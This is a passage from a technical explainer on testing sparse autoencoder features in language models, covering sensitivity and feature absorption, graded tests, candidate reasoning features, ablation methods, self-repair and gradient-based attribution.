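Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that sensitivity was harder to measure than specificity. A researcher can check specificity by collecting the tokens on which a feature is active. Checking sensitivity requires a fair sample of text in which the concept occurs, and the feature's activations can't be used to find one. The sample also has to cover the concept's different forms. Beckmann and Queloz describe an eye feature that is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the eyes in faces typed with punctuation, and on code that draws eyes. A sample of English sentences would test only a small part of that range.

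Low sensitivity can also result from how SAEs are trained. The sparsity constraint can cause a narrow feature to activate instead of a broader one that contains it, which researchers call feature absorption. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give the example of a feature for the word "short" that activates instead of a feature for words starting with S.

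The cause is the same as in the earlier example of red, blue and purple. If the first axis represents "starts with S" and the second represents whatever else is distinctive about "short", then most S-words have the activation (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1). Using one diagonal feature for "short" incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two features along the axes, so training favours an SAE that replaces the second feature with a diagonal one. In that SAE, the "starts with S" feature has strength 0 on "short".

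Red and blue can occur separately, so it is useful for an SAE to have a feature for each. But the word "short" never occurs without its initial S, so an SAE can represent both with one feature and lose no information.

A specificity test would not detect this. If "short" and a few other common words with their own features made up 30% of the S-words in a text, the "starts with S" feature could have a specificity of 100% and still miss 30% of the cases. The model's activations would still contain the property, since the vector (1, 1) has a component of 1 along the first axis. A strength of zero is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, at least until someone has tested the feature on examples chosen by whether they contain the concept.

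### Varying the concept in steps

The tests so far check whether a concept is present. To claim that a feature's activation strength measures how much of the concept is present, researchers also need a graded test, in which they vary the concept in steps and check whether the activation strength changes with it.

Testing whether activation strength tracks a concept assumes the scaling requirement of the linear representation hypothesis, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes. If a direction represents an ordered property, such as sentiment or the size of an object, then moving an activation further along it should increase that property. Braun illustrates this for both properties with a diagram of the hypothesis, not measured data. The thesis also notes that the property may stop changing beyond some distance, and that distance may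 mean something else for unordered categories such as languages or animals. Braun also cites experiments, mostly on recurrent networks, that found "onion-like" axes, where small and large values represent different classes of thing, so a larger value would not mean more of any property.

A graded test of a sentiment feature could take one sentence about a meal and change the verdict from "dreadful" to "passable" to "superb". It should also include phrases whose overall sentiment differs from that of their individual words. One of Braun's examples is the reply "Not too bad actually", which contains a negative word but is mildly positive. A feature that tracks sentiment should respond to the whole phrase, while one that tracks vocabulary would respond to "bad".

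For some properties, human ratings already provide a scale. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used human ratings for 52 category-property pairs, such as animals rated for size or speed. They showed Llama 3 70B, an open language model, two examples with extreme values and asked it to rate each item in the category. They then built a direction for the property from the model's internal vectors. For animal size, they subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale. They compared every other animal's vector with that direction and checked whether the resulting order matched the human ratings.

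The two orderings mostly agreed. Xu and colleagues compared them using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations, with a median of 0.82. For comparison, the ratings from two halves of the human raters had a median correlation of 0.95. The result held when Xu and colleagues left out the extreme items. The weakest correlation was for the age of clothing.

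This is good evidence that distance along a direction can track a human scale, but it is not enough to support a claim about an SAE feature. Xu and colleagues constructed their directions from the extremes of the scale they wanted to measure, whereas an SAE learns its features without that guidance. They also took the vectors just before the model gave a rating, so the direction may partly represent the upcoming rating and might not work on a story in which a whale happens to appear. They note that models do not necessarily use these representations when generating ordinary text.

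A rank correlation also supports only claims about order. If a feature's activations are 1, 2, 50 and 51 at four evenly spaced levels of a property, the rank correlation is 1, even though the middle step is 48 times as large as each of the other two.

### Telling a model to think harder about bread

Another kind of graded test keeps the text the same and changes only the instruction. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked models to copy a neutral sentence exactly while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread. They set the intensity with either the words "think intensely about" or a number from 1 to 4 "out of 4". For each concept, they computed a direction by taking the residual stream at the end of the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for unrelated words. They then measured how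 far the residual stream extended along this direction at each token of the copied sentence.

The researchers tested 25 open-weight models. In most of them, the order of the readings matched the order of the numbers. "Think intensely" worked well in some models but less consistently across the group, and the researchers suggest that models may represent such adverbs differently. In Gemma 3 27B, the ordering was close to chance in the first half of the network and improved in the second half. Someone running this test at an early layer could wrongly conclude that the model has no graded representation of bread.

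The results do not fit any of the four interpretations well. A sentence about a crowded bus contains no bread to any degree, and the evidence that the prompt mentions bread is equally strong at intensity 1 and intensity 4. Bread does not help predict the next token either, because the model only has to copy the sentence. The projection seems to track something like how much attention the prompt calls for the model to give the concept. That is still a quantity, but using the projection to measure what the copied text is about would give a wrong answer at every intensity.

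Two details limit how far the readings can be compared. First, in the models that Kowalski and colleagues could analyse by type of word, the effect was largest on punctuation and on words like "the", so the same instruction gives different readings at different tokens. Second, they use the raw projection, which grows if the whole residual stream gets longer, so part of an increase could be a change of scale. In a separate experiment, in which Gemma 3 27B had to factor polynomials, they corrected for general increases by subtracting the average rise along 29 other concept directions. The reading for the instructed concept still rose more than this average, except perhaps on the hardest problems, where the uncertainty range included zero. That experiment compared an instruction to think about a concept with no instruction at all, so it does not show that the differences between intensities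 would remain after the same correction.

### Candidate features for reasoning

Abstract concepts are harder to test because they tend to appear with particular words. Researchers looking for "reasoning features" often run a model on worked solutions and on ordinary text, and pick the features that are much more active on the solutions. However, worked solutions also contain more phrases like "wait", "let us consider" and "therefore". Ma and colleagues examined whether these features respond to the reasoning or to the phrases.

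They gave a theoretical reason to expect the phrases. Suppose each reasoning activation is the sum of a fixed cue of size $a$ along one direction and a part of typical length $b$ that varies between solutions and spreads randomly over many other directions. As in the derivation of shrinkage, an L1 penalty shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared length. The components of the varying part have a typical size of only 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.25. On average about one of the 100 stays nonzero, and the varying part keeps roughly 0.2% of its squared length. The two parts started out equally large, but almost only the cue remains. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. The model is deliberately simple, and they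 offer it as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

For the experiments, they took 1,000 texts each from a collection of reasoning and from a large collection of general text, and cut them to 64 tokens. For each text they recorded a feature's highest activation. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

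$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant leaves *d* unchanged, so the length of the decoder direction doesn't affect it. The top 100 features became the candidates. Their average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across models, layers and reasoning datasets, a medium to large effect by the usual conventions.

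Activation strength is a less reliable guide to whether any single text involves reasoning. Ma and colleagues ranked the features of Gemma 3 4B by how often a random reasoning text activated them more strongly than a random ordinary text did. The average for the top 100 was 67%, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of candidate features also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for a set of mathematics problems were also in the top 100 for a set of general questions. If these features represented reasoning in general, one would expect a much larger overlap.

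### Inserting a few tokens

Next, Ma and colleagues tested whether the characteristic words were enough to activate the candidate features. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted some of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, or inserting short phrases. They calculated Cohen's *d* between the feature's activation on the altered and unaltered texts, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect on it.

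In the 14 main configurations (combinations of model, layer and dataset), between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens with at least a small effect (*d* ≥ 0.2), and between 23% and 66% responded with a large one (*d* ≥ 0.8). Across all 22 configurations, including eight with other models or other ways of ranking features, between 43% and 96% showed at least a small effect. The Gemma 2 models responded least. In Gemma 2 2B, only one or two of the 100 candidates showed a large effect.

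Choosing the best of eight methods tends to inflate the results, but probably not by much. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of *d* is about 0.06, so chance would rarely produce a value of 0.2. A more serious problem is that the altered texts were compared with unaltered text. Any three odd tokens at the front of a passage could change a feature's activation, and placing tokens at the front was the most effective method for about 70% of the features in the configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the methods. Inserting unrelated tokens in the same places would show how much of the effect is due to the specific words.

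The absolute activations are also less clear-cut than the classification suggests. In that same configuration (layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B), the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so the inserted tokens raised it almost to the level of real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the median after insertion was still less than half that on reasoning text. A few very high values may account for most of the agreement between the means. Still, inserting a handful of words affects many of the candidates in a way we wouldn't expect if they represented reasoning itself.

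### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidate features did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these per configuration using another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. Given a feature's top tokens and examples, Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might follow, then wrote texts to find false positives and false negatives. A false positive was a text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning examples. A false negative was a paraphrase of a strongly activating example that activated the feature to less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

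In the main configurations, they examined 248 features this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature, for example, was active on a passage that talks through a subtraction problem about a child's stickers, with phrases like "I need to", but not on an impersonal version of the same problem. It was also active on a text about filtering a colony's water supply "effectively" and "comprehensively". Gemini concluded that the feature tracks a first-person template with adverbs like these.

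That example is convincing, but some of the others are debatable. Several of the false positives give sensibly ordered instructions for crossing a mountain pass or a jungle, which arguably involves planning. Some of the paraphrases remove the deliberation along with the wording. For example, a passage in which the writer works out how to answer a question about recent AI research becomes a plain statement about generative AI. If the feature is inactive on the paraphrase, that may be because the paraphrase contains less reasoning.

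The search also didn't include a feature that was expected to pass. Most features have some false positives at lower strengths, as the specificity curves show, and a capable language model with ten attempts may be able to find counterexamples to almost any label. Running the same procedure on a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would show how strict the test is. If that feature failed too, we would learn less about reasoning in particular from the score of zero out of 248.

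Finally, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate features, adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell or stayed the same. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but a drop of 24 percentage points is large. That drop does not show that the feature represents reasoning, because steering this strongly could disrupt the model regardless of what the direction represents.

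### What counts as a reasoning feature

The score of zero also depends on a strict definition. Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text, does not respond to text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stays stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different vocabulary or style.

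This definition rules out a feature for the word "wait", even if strengthening it made the model write "wait" more often and go back over its work. That seems right if the feature is claimed to represent reconsidering, since the model may tend to reconsider after writing "wait", whatever caused it to write the word. But the definition also rules out a feature that responds to both the word and the act of reconsidering, and one that represents only first-person reasoning. Such features could play a part in how a model solves problems. Ma and colleagues accept that mixed features like these may exist, and that reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would meet the definition alone. Their results are evidence against using the strength of a single contrastively selected feature to measure how much reasoning a text contains, but they leave open whether the model represents reasoning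 in some other form.

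## Measuring a feature's effect by removing it

Researchers ablate a feature, meaning they remove it, to test whether it affects what the model writes, because even a feature that tracks its concept perfectly may have no effect.

### The procedure

The basic experiment has six steps.

1. Choose the prompts. One prompt is enough for a claim about one answer, but a claim about how the model recalls facts needs many. To study what supports correct answers, use prompts that the model gets right.
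2. Choose the token positions at which to remove the feature.
3. Choose the output to measure, such as the difference between two tokens' logits.
4. Choose the value that will replace the feature's activation.
5. Run the model once as it is and once with the replacement, keeping everything else at that layer the same, including the SAE's error term.
6. Subtract one output from the other, and repeat for the remaining prompts.

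How much of a feature an edit removes depends on the token positions where it is applied. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers might be active on both "Bryant" and "basketball", and later layers could read it from either token. Removing it only at "basketball" might then leave the model's answer unchanged, even if removing it everywhere changes the answer.

Each output measure has limits. A logit difference shows whether the feature helped or hurt an answer, but the researcher has to name the two answers in advance. KL divergence registers any change in the next-token distribution, including changes unrelated to the concept, and it has no sign to show whether the feature helped or hurt. Accuracy misses changes that leave the model's answer the same, such as a fall in logit difference from 5 to 1. In an April 2024 Anthropic update, Jack Lindsey used the average rise in the model's loss on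 text where the feature was active, which shows whether the predictions got worse but not how.

The earlier two-feature SAE shows why the error term should stay. Its input was (3.2, 1.6), its reconstruction was (2.9, 1.2), and the output $L$ was $x_1 - 2$, clipped to between 0 and 2. Removing feature 2 takes 0.9 off $x_1$ and lowers $L$ from 1.2 to 0.3. If a researcher instead compares the unmodified model with a run on the reconstruction minus feature 2, $L$ falls from 1.2 to 0. The extra 0.3 comes from the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Leaving the error out of both runs also gives a wrong result. The effect of feature 1 would then be 0.9 instead of 1.2, because $L$ would start lower than in the real model.

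Keeping the error has a drawback. If the SAE captured only part of the Lakers concept, the rest is in the error term, where later layers can still use it. According to Anthropic's summary of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues treated the error as a separate component so that they could measure its effect too. This accounts for the whole activation, but the error is hard to interpret, and if an SAE had no features, the error would contain everything.

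### What to put in the feature's place

Removing a feature means replacing its value with another, because later layers always receive some value for it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways this replacement can harm performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the original value carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations and produce a state that never occurred in training. A measured effect generally includes both, but only deletion reflects how much the model needed the feature.

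Zero is the simplest replacement and needs no reference data. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value for an attention head, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a head's neutral state. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) says that setting even an irrelevant component to zero could push relevant components in later layers into unfamiliar states. In its experiments, zero ablation did so much damage that the researchers had to keep more of the model to maintain performance.

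These objections are weaker for an SAE feature, because SAE features are so sparse that Templeton and colleagues treat inactivity as their default condition. Zeroing one can still produce an unusual combination of values, for example if it removes the Los Angeles feature but leaves the Lakers feature active, when the second never occurs without the first in ordinary text. Zero is also a poor reference for a feature that is active almost everywhere, such as the earlier example whose value is 5 on most text and 6 on one sentence.

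Mean ablation replaces a feature's value with its average over a reference dataset, so it measures the effect of the difference between the value on this input and that average. In the example just mentioned, it removes about 1 unit, whereas zero ablation removes 6. For a rare feature, the average over ordinary text is close to zero, so the two methods give nearly the same result. Over a narrow dataset, their results can be completely different. If every prompt asks for the capital of a state, a "capital" feature will have a similar value on all of them. Mean ablation will then hardly change that value and will show almost no effect, even if the model could not answer without the feature.

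Resample ablation replaces a feature's value with its value on another prompt, so the replacement is one the model really produces. Results from random prompts are noisy, so researchers average over several draws. A matched prompt makes the test more specific. For example, substituting values from the same question about a player for a New York team should change the Lakers and California features but leave the "capital" feature roughly unchanged. Li and Janson point out that someone has to devise suitable pairs for each task, and that the second prompt may still supply useful information about the first.

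"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" proposes replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less average damage, because the average damage from a random replacement is an average over constants that each do at least as much. The paper tested attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons in GPT-2 Small on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John that Makelov and colleagues used. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The paper attributes the extra damage under those methods to spoofing, in which the replacement value itself disrupts later computation. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation measures no effect if a task always requires the same value of a feature, because that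 value is the best constant.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these methods on a common scale. It takes two prompts that differ in one property, such as a true and a false version of a statement, and calculates how much of the difference between their activations a replacement removes. Suppose a unit has a value of 6 on the true version and 2 on the false one, and averages 5 over the dataset.

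| Replacement | New value | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 5 | 25% |
| Value from the false version | 2 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 150% |

Mean ablation leaves most of the signal in place here, while zero ablation pushes the component past its value in the opposite case. The fraction of the signal each method removes varies between prompt pairs, so two methods can disagree about a component just because they changed it by different amounts.

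The small hobbyist study *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. It examines an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Setting one attention head's output to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, and the writer had half drafted a post saying that this head drives the feature. Replacing the output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%. The study covers only one feature at one layer, but anyone who finds a large effect under zero ablation can repeat the measurement with a second replacement. If the claim holds under only one of the two, the evidence for it is weak.

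### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Templeton and colleagues applied zero ablation to the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". They ablated every active feature, one at a time, and measured how each ablation changed the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's most likely alternative among single-token capitals.

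The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These match the steps a person might take, since Bryant played for the Lakers, who play in Los Angeles, which is in California.

Activation strength would have been a poor way to find the Lakers, California, and Los Angeles features, which ranked only 70th, 97th, and 162nd by activation on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten ranked highest by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of the ablation effect.

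An overlap of three out of ten is still better than chance, since two random lists of ten drawn from at least 162 active features would share at most about 0.6 features on average. Activation strength therefore contained some information about which features mattered for the answer, but far too little for someone who examined only the most strongly active ones.

The researchers then asked about the biggest rival of the team Bryant played for, expecting an answer that begins with "Boston", for the Boston Celtics. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, while the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. We would expect this if those features contribute to the particular answer, since the state is irrelevant to the rivalry. The result also rules out the idea that every feature associated with Bryant would have a large effect on every question about him.

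Templeton and colleagues warn that the example is "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, they found features related to trivia questions or to places in general, which may have led the model to name a city rather than something else. On some other prompts, the features with large effects mostly represented the words of the input or the upcoming output, and the researchers found no interesting intermediate steps. They suspect that the relevant computation for those prompts happened before or after the middle layer that their SAE covers.

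Across this prompt and the one about John, who wants to be alone, ablation effects had a correlation of 0.12 with activation strength and about 0.81 with attribution. On the prompt about John, excluding features strongly active on the start-of-sequence token, the most active feature, which represents the desire to be alone, did have a large effect. The next two most active features responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone", while the sadness feature had one of the two largest effects. Two prompts are very few, but they are enough to show that the most active features need not be the ones that produce an answer.

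### When activation strength predicts the effect well

A more recent result appears to contradict this. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) ablated features of a TopK SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, a small open model, by setting them to zero. He selected 71 features using 18 contexts and tested them on 18 other groups of contexts, where 57 of the features were active. This gave 303 ablations. For each, he measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without the feature. The rank correlation between activation strength and this divergence was 0.896.

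He also tested a prediction called the Fisher estimate, which reached 0.997. It starts from the change that an edit makes to each token's logit. If token $t$ has probability $p_t$ and its logit changes by $\Delta\ell_t$, then for small changes

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\,(\Delta\ell_t - \overline{\Delta\ell})^2$$

where $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change, weighted by probability. In other words, the divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes.

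If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and an edit changes their logits by (1, 0), the average change is 0.5, the variance is 0.25, and the estimate is half the variance, or 0.125 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) The new probabilities are about 0.731 and 0.269, and the true divergence is 0.120 nats. If both logits rise by 1, the estimate is zero, which is correct because softmax gives the same probabilities as before. The approximation gets worse as the edit grows. For a change of (3, 0), the estimate is 1.125 nats and the true value is 0.855.

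To predict the logit changes, Picozzi uses the network's derivatives on the unmodified prompt. If removing the feature changes the activation by $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\Delta\mathbf{h}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{G}$ records how sensitive the next-token distribution is to a small movement in each direction. The rank correlation of 0.997 shows that the approximation ordered these edits almost perfectly. This is not independent evidence that the features matter, because the estimate is an approximation of the same divergence it predicts. Rank correlation also does not measure whether the estimates are the right size, so it would be just as high if every estimate were 30% too high.

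### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies measured different outputs, and that alone could account for much of the gap between 0.12 and 0.896. For a small edit to a feature with strength $a_i$ and unit direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$,

$$\text{effect on a logit difference} \approx a_i\,(\nabla L\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i)$$
$$\text{KL divergence} \approx \frac{a_i^2}{2}\,(\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i)$$

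Activation strength appears in both formulas. In the effect on a logit difference, it multiplies a factor that may be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on how the feature's direction affects those two answers. In the KL divergence, its square multiplies a factor that is never negative. If that factor varies less between features than $a_i^2$ does, removing the most strongly active features will tend to cause the largest divergence. Three made-up features illustrate this.

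| Feature | Strength | $\nabla L\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ | Effect on the logit difference | $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i^{\top}\mathbf{G}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Activation strength ranks the features perfectly by KL divergence, yet the weakest feature supports the answer most.

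A logit difference can also miss a large change. Suppose that Sacramento and Albany together have half of the probability, and an ablation lowers both of their logits by 1 without changing the others. The difference between the two cities stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.120 nats. Ablating a feature that promotes city names in general could have this result. If the researcher compared Sacramento with "the" instead of Albany, the logit difference would fall by 1, which may be why Templeton and colleagues found different features with different comparison tokens.

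Picozzi's data also show that the best predictor depends on what is being predicted. Attribution had a correlation of 0.987 with the absolute size of the effect on his chosen objective, but only 0.506 with the fraction of the probability change that fell on a selected token. The squared predicted effect on the objective, divided by the Fisher estimate, had a correlation of 0.935 with that fraction.

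The studies also differ in ways other than the choice of output. The 303 ablations cover 57 features, so each feature appears about five times on average, in different contexts. A feature usually has a larger effect where it is more active, so comparing it with itself across contexts can raise the overall correlation. The Kobe Bryant ranking compares different features on one prompt, which is a harder test. Picozzi's experiment also used selected features from one SAE, whereas Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature in a much larger model. Separating these explanations would require measuring both outputs in the same ablations and calculating the correlation within each prompt.

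The results are compatible on the present evidence, because activation strength can be a fair guide to how much an ablation will disturb the output as a whole without showing which features support a particular answer. Neither study can rank features that its SAE failed to learn, and SAE training favours features with large activations. If training neglects features with small activations but strong effects on the output, as Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), activation strength looks like a better guide among learned features than it would among all the features the model represents.

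### Class-selective units in image classifiers

The distinction between overall and specific effects resolved part of an older puzzle. Some units in image classifiers respond much more to one class, such as cats, than to any other, and one might expect the network to depend on these units most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's selectivity as

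$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers ablated units and found that selectivity was a poor predictor of how much the network's overall accuracy fell.

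Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but they also measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing one unit could severely reduce accuracy on particular classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted that loss well. Such losses may barely change overall accuracy. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that matters only for the cat class can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

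Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, intervened during training instead, adding a term to the loss that pushed selectivity up or down. In one network trained on small photographs in ten classes, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, whereas increasing it made their networks less accurate. So a network can classify well without highly selective units. This doesn't show whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has, which ablation tests.

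### Redundancy

An ablation effect near zero does not show that a feature played no part in an answer. Suppose that an output depends on two features through

$$F = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

and that both equal 1. Removing either one leaves $F$ at 1, so each has an ablation effect of zero. Removing both takes $F$ to 0. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they account for the whole output.

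Removing features one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. If $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ and both features equal 1, removing either takes $F$ from 1 to 0. The separate effects add up to 2, although removing both features lowers $F$ by only 1. Ablation effects therefore can't generally be read as shares of the output.

Redundancy seems likely in the Kobe Bryant example, because the model could get from Bryant to California through the Lakers, through Los Angeles or by a direct association. Testing groups of features can reveal this redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. 300 active features form 44,850 pairs, so researchers need a basis for choosing which to test.

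In the hobbyist study of repeated words, the writer removed increasingly large groups of the features that responded most to repetition. The model's accuracy at copying, initially about 58%, fell by 2.6 percentage points without the top 5 features, by 4.7 without the top 10, by 8.9 without the top 25 and by 10.1 without the top 50. Removing 50 random features lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. The ability was spread over many features, so testing only the top few would have missed most of the effect. When the writer retrained the SAE from two other random starting points, removing the top 50 features reduced accuracy by 18.8 and 12.2 points, so the exact size of the drops means little.

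### Self-repair in language models

In real language models, other components often seem to compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. The drop in the output can therefore be much smaller than the missing component's own contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in factual recall, where removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to single attention heads and to the whole range of text used in pretraining, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

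Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent repair comes from components that were already opposing the ablated one, rather than from a backup that switches on after damage, like the one in the example with the maximum. Suppose that a feature adds 5 to a logit difference, and a later unit reads the feature and subtracts 3, for a net contribution of 2. If we remove the feature, we lose the 5, but the later unit no longer subtracts 3, so the output falls by only 2. The model appears to have repaired 3 of the 5 lost, but the later unit is following the same rule as before. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

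A single ablation cannot show whether later units act as a backup for a signal or as a counterweight to it, because it tests only one changed value. If the signal is weakened in steps, a backup should stay inactive until the signal is largely gone, while a counterweight should change in proportion to it. Researchers tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They moved those neurons in steps towards their values on the opposite statement and measured what later units contributed at each step.

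Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. This supports the counterweight account for that task, but many smooth curves would also have predicted the intermediate points well. They also chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. Their evidence concerns neurons and other directions taken from the weights, and SAE features may behave differently.

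Even with self-repair, an ablation effect correctly measures how much the output would change without the feature, which is 2 in the counterweight example. The feature's direct contribution is 5, which researchers can measure by holding the later unit at its original value during the ablated run. The maximum example is harder to interpret, because removing either feature alone would leave the output the same, yet it would be odd to say that neither produced it. *The Hydra Effect* raises this question for attention layers, asking whether the layer that had the effect in the intact network is responsible for the answer, or the circuits that compensate once it is gone. An ablation effect cannot settle this, so researchers who claim that a feature "did not matter" should say whether they also removed its likely substitutes.

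## Estimating effects with gradients and ranking features

Ablating features one at a time quickly adds up to a lot of compute. With 300 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 6,000 combinations of feature and position to test, and most studies need many prompts. Attribution, which did well on the Kobe Bryant prompt, avoids most of that computation, but it is only an estimate and can miss an important feature completely.

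### One backward pass for all features

A feature's attribution is its activation strength times the slope of the output $L$ along its direction, or $a_i\,(\nabla L\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i)$. A feature with strength 6 and slope 0.1 has an attribution of 0.6. A feature with strength 2 and slope −0.5 has an attribution of −1, so removing it should raise the output by about 1.

The same slopes give estimates for other edits. If mean ablation lowers the first feature from 6 to 5, the estimated loss is 0.1, and if steering adds 3 units, the estimated gain is 0.3. An attribution is therefore an estimate for a specific edit and a specific output.

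One gradient is enough because a single backward pass yields the slope of $L$ in every coordinate of the residual stream at every token. After an ordinary run of the model (a forward pass), the backward pass starts from the output and works back through the layers, using the derivatives at each layer to calculate those at the layer before. A researcher can then take the dot product of these slopes with each decoder direction without running the model again. Changing the output, for example by comparing "Sacramento" with "the" instead of "Albany", requires another backward pass.

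### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient describes the output only near the model's current state, but an ablation can move a feature a long way. Take an output that rises with a feature until it reaches a limit:

$$F(x) = \min(x, 1)$$

If $x = 2$, the output is 1 and a small change in $x$ has no effect, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But removing the feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so the ablation effect is 1. Researchers call this saturation. It is more likely to affect strongly active features than weak ones, because they are more likely to be past such a limit.

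Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a baseline $x_0$ to the current value:

$$(x-x_0)\int_0^1 F'\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the length of the path, 2, gives 1, the same as the ablation effect. In practice, a program estimates the average from a few points, such as 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

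For one feature with everything else held fixed, the integral always equals the exact ablation effect. However, each feature then needs its own path with several gradients, which costs more than simply running the ablation. Moving all the features along one shared path is much cheaper, but the result is no longer an ablation effect. Suppose that

$$F(x_1,x_2) = \min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

and both features equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has an ablation effect of 0. On the shared path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both gradients are 1 up to the halfway point and 0 after it, so each feature receives 0.5. The two scores add up to the output, but neither gives the loss from removing one feature.

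### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Attribution patching makes the same straight-line estimate when the replacement value comes from another prompt. If a component's activation is $\mathbf{n}$ on the original prompt and $\mathbf{n}'$ on the other, the estimated change in $L$ is $(\mathbf{n}'-\mathbf{n})\cdot\nabla L$, with the gradient taken on the original prompt.

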